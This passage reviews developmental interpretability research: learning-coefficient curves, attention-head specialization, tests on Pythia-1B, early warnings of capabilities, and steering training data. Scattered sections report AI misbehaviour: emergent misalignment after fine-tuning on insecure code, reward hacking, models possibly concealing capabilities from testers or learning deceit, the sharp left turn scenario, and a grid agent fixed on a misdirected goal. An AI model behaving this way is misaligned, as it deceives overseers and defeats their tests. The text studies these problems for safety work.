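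The LLC fell during stage 3 of the language model and during stages 3 and 4 of the regression transformer, whereas it rises in all the transitions described by Chen and colleagues. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a lower LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but they call a full explanation an open problem. That observation doesn't explain the timing, since the posterior should favour a simpler, equally accurate solution from the start. A more natural reading is that SGD took a long time to reach a region the posterior already favoured. If so, the Bayesian account describes where the network ends up in these stages but not when it gets there.

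During stages 3 and 4 of the regression transformer's training, many weights in the final normalization layer, which rescales the network's internal signals before the output, went to zero. The network then based its prediction on a few dimensions, so many other parameters stopped affecting the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this accounts for part of the fall in the LLC. Over the same stages, the network kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on inputs several times larger than those it had trained on. The ordinary test loss alone would have shown steady progress. This is arguably the paper's most useful result for safety, since the LLC curve marked off a period when the network was becoming less robust.

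The induction circuit also began to form earlier than its behaviour suggests. During stage 2, the heads that would later make up the circuit started to write to and read from the same part of the network's internal signal. Neither the model's outputs nor the heads' attention patterns yet showed any measurable sign of the circuit. The researchers found this early change by directly measuring how the heads connect, and they knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit.

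### Measuring one attention head at a time

A single number for a whole network can't show which part of it is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore measured each attention head separately, letting the sampler move only that head's weights. To measure what a head contributes to one kind of text, they computed the loss on that text alone. They applied both measurements to the same two-layer architecture, which has eight heads per layer.

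The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm, given no information about what the heads did, sorted the curves into groups that matched the heads' functions. For example, it grouped induction heads together, and did the same with heads that mainly memorize common word sequences. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as copying a pattern or closing a bracket, ended with lower refined LLCs than heads that memorize. Among the memorizing heads, those with higher values had memorized more sequences. This is consistent with the idea that the LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a component.

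The experiment with computer code is more convincing because the researchers made predictions and then tested them. Code repeats its own syntax and variable names, so they expected induction heads to have higher values on code than on general text and memorizing heads to have lower ones, and both predictions held. The measurement also distinguished the two induction heads. Their values on general text were almost identical at the end of training, but one had a much higher value on code, which suggested that it had specialized further. To check this, Wang and colleagues disabled each head in turn and looked at where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value, those places more often involved punctuation and special characters.

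They also used the refined LLC to find a previously unknown circuit in which heads in different layers cooperate to predict longer word sequences. They say they have reason to trust the ordering of the heads, but don't claim that the absolute values are accurate. These results don't require accurate absolute values, because they depend on which head has the higher value and on the shapes of the curves. The main limitation is that the analysis centres on 16 heads in a very small model, though it includes some checks on models trained from other random seeds.

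### A test on a billion-parameter model

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues ran a harder test of the same idea on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. They asked whether geometry changes at the time and place that a mechanism forms, using a mechanism they had identified without geometry. The task was to close nested brackets correctly. By disabling components and observing the damage, they assigned 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks to a five-stage circuit that encodes each bracket, tracks which ones are open and produces the matching closing bracket. Removing the signal that carries the list of open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing random signals of the same size left it at around 60 per cent.

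They then followed all 144 components through the 154 published checkpoints. They measured geometry mainly with the Fisher trace, a measure of curvature that adds up how sharply the model's predictions change as a component's weights move in each direction. They measured mechanism by how much the predictions changed when they switched the component off. Changes in the two measures between neighbouring checkpoints had a median rank correlation of 0.51, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97 per cent of components, and a fresh set of inputs gave a similar result.

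Most of this agreement comes from a trend shared across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's Fisher trace with the typical causal curve across the model instead of the component's own, the correlation was 0.50. The correlation was also only slightly higher inside the bracket circuit (0.56) than outside it (0.49). A monitor based on the Fisher trace could detect that something in the model was changing, but would be poor at locating the change.

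Another of their measures, which counts the directions in which the weights are tightly constrained, is closer to the LLC and was much more specific to the individual component. Across all components, its changes correlated at 0.40 with changes in causal effect, but for the 26 components in the circuit, the correlation was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew in importance by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained, so the count barely changed. This is a serious problem for the agenda, because a capability could strengthen in the same way without much effect on a measure of degeneracy. The count also kept rising, without levelling off, as they lowered the curvature threshold for treating a direction as constrained. This fits Vaintrob's complaint that real networks lack the clean separation between flat and curved directions that SLT relies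 on.

The standard sampling method did worse. Ji and colleagues ran it on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints, with the usual localization strength of 100. The random noise moved the weights by about three times their typical size at the smaller step size and about seven times at the larger one. No chain ended in the region where the model's predictions stayed roughly the same, and at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative at each step size. Keeping the chains in that region took a localization strength of about 700,000. At that strength, the loss barely influenced where the sampler went, so the samples reflected only the prior, which is the bell curve that localization imposes around the checkpoint. Averaging the loss over such samples gives little more than the Fisher trace, a measure of ordinary curvature.

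This doesn't refute the published LLC curves for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, because Ji and colleagues didn't rerun those measurements. They ran chains of only 160 steps, scored only closing brackets, and used plain SGLD, which is less reliable than the RMSProp version. The earlier finding that models with higher estimates tolerate less rounding of their weights also still stands. But an estimate from a chain that moves this far from the solution describes how the model responds to large random damage, and SLT's theorems about the immediate neighbourhood of a solution don't apply to it. Anyone publishing an LLC curve at this scale should therefore report how far the samples moved and how much the model's predictions changed.

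Estimates from wandering chains can still contain information. In a separate run with much weaker localization, Ji and colleagues found that such estimates rose and fell with how well the model encoded the distance to the last unclosed bracket, with a median correlation of 0.46 after the same adjustments. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, however, the correlation was 0.02. The estimates followed the slow trend but missed the timing of changes, which a search for transitions needs. Pythia-1B may be a poor test of timing because it learns bracket matching gradually and incompletely, choosing the right closing bracket 59.5 per cent of the time at the end of training. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on a model of this size as it acquires an ability suddenly.

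## From detecting a transition to warning of a dangerous capability

Even if an LLC curve marked every large change in a network as it happened, it would protect people only if dangerous capabilities emerge during such changes and the signal came early and clearly enough for someone to act on it.

### Whether transitions deserve the central place

Wentworth argues that transitions are worth watching because extrapolation works between them but fails at them. Tests on the last checkpoint before a transition are therefore a poor guide to the checkpoint after it.

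But extrapolating between transitions works only if someone is measuring the right behaviour. The regression transformer's long decline on unusually large inputs was slow enough to extrapolate, but a researcher would have had to think of testing large inputs to notice it.

Kosoy would make generalization central instead. This seems the better target for safety, because a model can pass every test its developers run and still have learned the wrong rule, and it can learn that rule gradually. But a developer with thousands of checkpoints also needs to know which ones to examine, and Wentworth's argument is more useful for choosing them.

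The sharp left turn is the hardest case for both. Soares introduced the term in a 2022 post, predicting that some AI would eventually generalize far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without being explicitly trained in its most impressive skills. He predicted that, at the same time, its alignment would prove shallow and fail to carry over. He compared this to human evolution, in which natural selection shaped people for reproductive success, but they landed on the moon without adopting reproductive success as their goal.

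This scenario doesn't require a phase transition in training. People reached the moon using general abilities that humans already had, plus a lot of accumulated knowledge. An AI could likewise make the turn after training, partway through a long task, while its weights and LLC stay fixed. The turn could also occur between one model and a larger one trained from scratch, or when steady improvement passes some threshold in the outside world. The failure of alignment is even harder to find in the weights, because they need not change at all. A shallow constraint could remain unchanged until a new situation exposed its weakness.

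Developmental interpretability can address the version of this scenario in which a general reasoning mechanism forms abruptly during training, since an LLC curve might detect the change. But a model's behaviour can change abruptly even when the mechanisms behind it change gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a controlled experiment in which many attention heads each gradually became more induction-like, and their combined contributions produced a sharp change in the model's performance.

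### What a warning needs

To warn that a model is about to gain a dangerous capability, researchers must define what counts as having it. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sudden abilities reported in large language models were artefacts of how researchers scored them. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, a steady improvement in accuracy per token from 70 to 80, 90 and then 95 per cent raises the share of correct answers much more sharply, from 3 to 11, 35 and 60 per cent.

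All-or-nothing scoring explains some reported jumps, but not all. Barez and colleagues point to sharp changes in continuous measures and in internal representations during single training runs. For dangerous capabilities, the all-or-nothing score may also matter more, because an attack program with one wrong line often doesn't run, but the continuous score is still better for forecasting.

A warning also needs lead time, the training time between the alarm and the capability's arrival, and a known false-alarm rate, the share of runs without the capability that still trigger the alarm. A more sensitive threshold usually increases both, so neither figure means much without the other. The right balance depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Barez and colleagues cite research on forecasting whether a model will memorize a particular piece of text. In that case, a missed warning means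 training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm only wastes a cheap trial run. Stopping a frontier training run is expensive, so its developer would tolerate far fewer false alarms.

Detecting a change also doesn't by itself show whether the change is harmful. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) followed image models learning without labels and found that an early signal left its healthy course about eight epochs (passes through the data) before accuracy changed. Accuracy then fell in one run and rose in another. Each condition had only one run and the researchers set the thresholds afterwards, so even the lead time needs confirmation. An LLC curve is similarly ambiguous because it rises when a network learns something complex, whether grammar or deceit.

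*Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (2026) describes a predictor that could identify when a network was approaching a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data, using only information available up to the current training step. The researchers had specified in advance the misleading shortcut that the network would learn. Turning the predictions into an alarm would also require choosing acceptable warning times and false-warning rates, which they left to future work.

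Nobody has shown that the LLC can predict a transition. Barez and colleagues call the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective", since researchers detect transitions and match them to known events only after training. The survey makes nearly the same criticism of early-warning research in general, where researchers usually analyse a mechanism after it has formed, devise a measure of it, and apply that measure to earlier saved checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues found the early signs of the induction circuit in this way.

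The survey also describes developmental interpretability as mainly explanatory, and assigns prediction and intervention to a separate approach called Interpretability Across Time. This description fits the published results better than the aims of the 2023 proposal.

### Forecasting induction from a known precursor

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) provides the best evidence that such forecasts are possible. Howe predicted when small transformers would learn induction from the appearance of the previous-token head, the part of the induction circuit that forms first. This method doesn't use the LLC.

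Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated sequences, changing only the random seed. The alarm went off when the strongest previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10. Induction counted as present once the model's advantage on repeated text reached at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. An advantage of 2 nats makes the correct token about seven times as probable. An earlier definition used half of a run's own maximum score as the threshold, but it failed when one public model produced a late outlier.

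The models learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15 per cent of training, and the runs triggered it in almost the same order as they learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The best threshold on training loss, chosen with hindsight, ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, when the change was already under way.

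To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on a language without repetition, and five had only one layer. None set off the alarm, but the test was easy because without repetition a previous-token head would not have helped prediction, and the models never formed one. Howe then built a harder language, in which attending to the previous token helps prediction even when nothing repeats. The alarm went off falsely in all ten runs on this language where induction was impossible.

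Howe fixed this by also requiring an early rise in copying behaviour at the same evaluation. False alarms fell to zero out of ten, and the median lead in the runs that did learn induction was 1,900 steps. However, the alarm can now go off only after the capability has begun to show in the model's behaviour, which is a problem if the model might conceal the capability or if testers don't know how to elicit it.

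The forecasts held up in new settings, within limits. Howe fixed the original rule in advance and applied it to a wider model with less repetition, then to a different language of the simple kind. All 10 arrivals in the wider model fell within the predicted 300-step window, as did 9 of 10 in the new language. But halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and arrival. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant point, about 84 per cent of the way to arrival.

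Howe's revised rule multiplies the alarm time by 1.11 to 1.36. An alarm at step 5,400 therefore predicts arrival between about steps 6,000 and 7,300. The revised rule was right in all five runs at a new learning rate, but this window is more than four times as wide as the original.

Howe does not claim that the method works for frontier models. Other researchers had already worked out the induction circuit, so Howe knew which head to watch. For most capabilities of concern, nobody knows a precursor. Frontier developers also train each large model only once, so they cannot calibrate the forecast on a group of similar runs or measure false alarms on matched runs that lack the capability.

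Public checkpoints can't fill this gap. In Pythia and two generations of OLMo, another family of open language models, the previous-token head appears before induction. But all five Pythia models that Howe examined learned induction at about the same point, 2.1 billion tokens into training, and there was only one run for each configuration. Howe suggests that laboratories build libraries of runs in which a capability can't form. The obstacle is transfer, because thresholds fitted to one kind of task failed on another in Howe's separate experiments on grokking.

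Measuring the LLC doesn't require knowing the circuit, which could make it useful here, but the grokking experiments are a reason for caution. One general-purpose, label-free probe appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. It then failed a confirmation test that Howe had specified beforehand, giving warnings in runs that never generalized. Much of what it had detected was Howe's own changes to the training setup. Nobody has put the LLC through a comparable test, and the computation it requires is an obstacle to live monitoring.

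### The nearest tests on harmful traits

Induction is harmless in itself, but emergent misalignment lets researchers study a harmful trait under controlled conditions. It occurs when fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on a narrow task makes a model broadly misaligned. In the original example, fine-tuning on insecure code led a model to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

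*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) summarizes two 2025 studies that found abrupt changes. Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models through a very small set of added weights, and the direction responsible for misalignment formed within a narrow window of steps. Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour shifted well after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights. The signals Truong describes are weights, gradients and plain-English descriptions of behaviour, not the LLC.

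The delay after the gradient peak might leave time to act on a warning, but the loss can also be steep during harmless learning. The peak would therefore need testing on harmless fine-tuning runs before anyone could use it as an alarm.

Whether misalignment appears to emerge abruptly depends partly on what it is plotted against. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with training loss instead of training steps, mostly in models with 32 billion parameters. In most cases misalignment grew logarithmically as the loss fell. Misalignment could still rise abruptly over time if the loss dropped quickly over a few steps.

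The definition of misalignment is itself unsettled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that measured rates depend on the judge and the scoring threshold, and that misalignment can be hard to distinguish from a general loss of ability. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions raised measured misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the most downvoted ones.

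Other internal signals have come closer to a usable warning. Barez and colleagues report that features linked to particular personas sometimes revealed emergent misalignment before behavioural tests did. They also describe a predictor of reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward while the real quality of its work falls. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, the predictor would rate the first as riskier 82 per cent of the time.

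The survey also cites Zhang and colleagues for predicting a model's alignment before fine-tuning begins, but their finding is narrower. A model's activations on a question before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in alignment scores between questions afterwards. This helps identify which questions will draw bad answers, but not when misalignment will appear during fine-tuning.

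The closest test using the LLC itself involves a misdirected goal in a toy environment. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, rewarded an agent for reaching cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and only later went straight to the cheese. The estimated LLC rose sharply at both changes, while regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, fell.

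The LLC rose when the agent settled on the corner and rose again when it gave the corner up. An observer couldn't tell from the curve alone which change was welcome. Elliott and colleagues also extend SLT to reinforcement learning, and their theory allows the posterior to prefer a simple policy over a better but more complex one. An agent could therefore stay with the corner indefinitely, and an alarm for transitions would not warn of this danger because the transition away from the corner would never happen.

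### From detection to intervention

Wang and Murfet moved the programme from reading a network's structure towards choosing it. In *Patterning*, they start from susceptibilities, which measure how a property of the posterior, such as the LLC of one solution, responds to a small change in the training data. If dh is the change in the data and dμ the resulting change in a set of such properties, then

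dμ = χ dh

where χ is the matrix of susceptibilities. To get a wanted change in the properties, they invert the relationship:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired effect. The equation assumes small changes. It also describes the posterior, so using it in ordinary training depends on the unproven link between the posterior and SGD.

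The first experiment targeted the induction circuit in a language model with 3 million parameters. The researchers used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, then gave those tokens a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the training loss. At weight 0, induction heads almost completely failed to form. At weight 4, they formed earlier, and models often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. Calculating the weights took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. Howe prevented induction by simply removing repetition from the data, so this result is better evidence that susceptibilities find the right tokens than that they are needed to control induction.

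The second experiment is a better test of the theory. Small transformers learned to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested, from data in which every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses was also correctly nested. Checking the nesting and counting the parentheses both fit this data perfectly, so SLT predicts that the posterior will favour the solution with the lower LLC. A network's answer on a string such as ")(" shows which method it uses.

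Wang and Murfet added strings to the training data that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. These strings raised the LLC of networks that checked nesting but barely changed it for networks that counted. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count. Their average accuracy on the revealing strings was 0.4 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for networks trained on the original data.

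Wang and Murfet tried to push networks the other way with strings that should have raised the LLC of the counting solution. The strings instead lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered it more for nesting. Average accuracy still rose to about 50 per cent. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the small-change approximation. This is worrying for a method that might one day have to steer a dangerous model, because the intervention worked even though the prediction behind it was wrong.

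The method also needed examples of both solutions. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities on networks that already counted or already checked nesting. To steer a model away from deception in the same way, a developer would presumably need a deceptive model to measure, or some other description of the structure to avoid.

Both experiments changed the data from the start of training, so neither needed a transition detector. Wang and Murfet want to adjust the data during training instead, perhaps only in short critical periods, which would make a detector useful. Barez and colleagues outline a similar process, in which developers set an acceptable range for a quantity in advance, monitor it, intervene when it leaves that range, and then test the model again. No published system does all of this at scale.

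Resolution has kept patterning as a goal. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that Resolution's AI agents took about a week to produce a computer-checked proof of the resolution of singularities, a theorem on which Watanabe's theory depends. The estimated cost was $135,000. Resolution expects the work to help it understand sampling better and, through that, shape how models learn.

In its launch post, Resolution wrote that SLT might show when to intervene for the greatest effect, but not what behaviour to aim for. For that, Resolution looks to scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors, such as having them debate. It expects those methods to run into obstacles too unless researchers understand which heuristics models are likely to learn.
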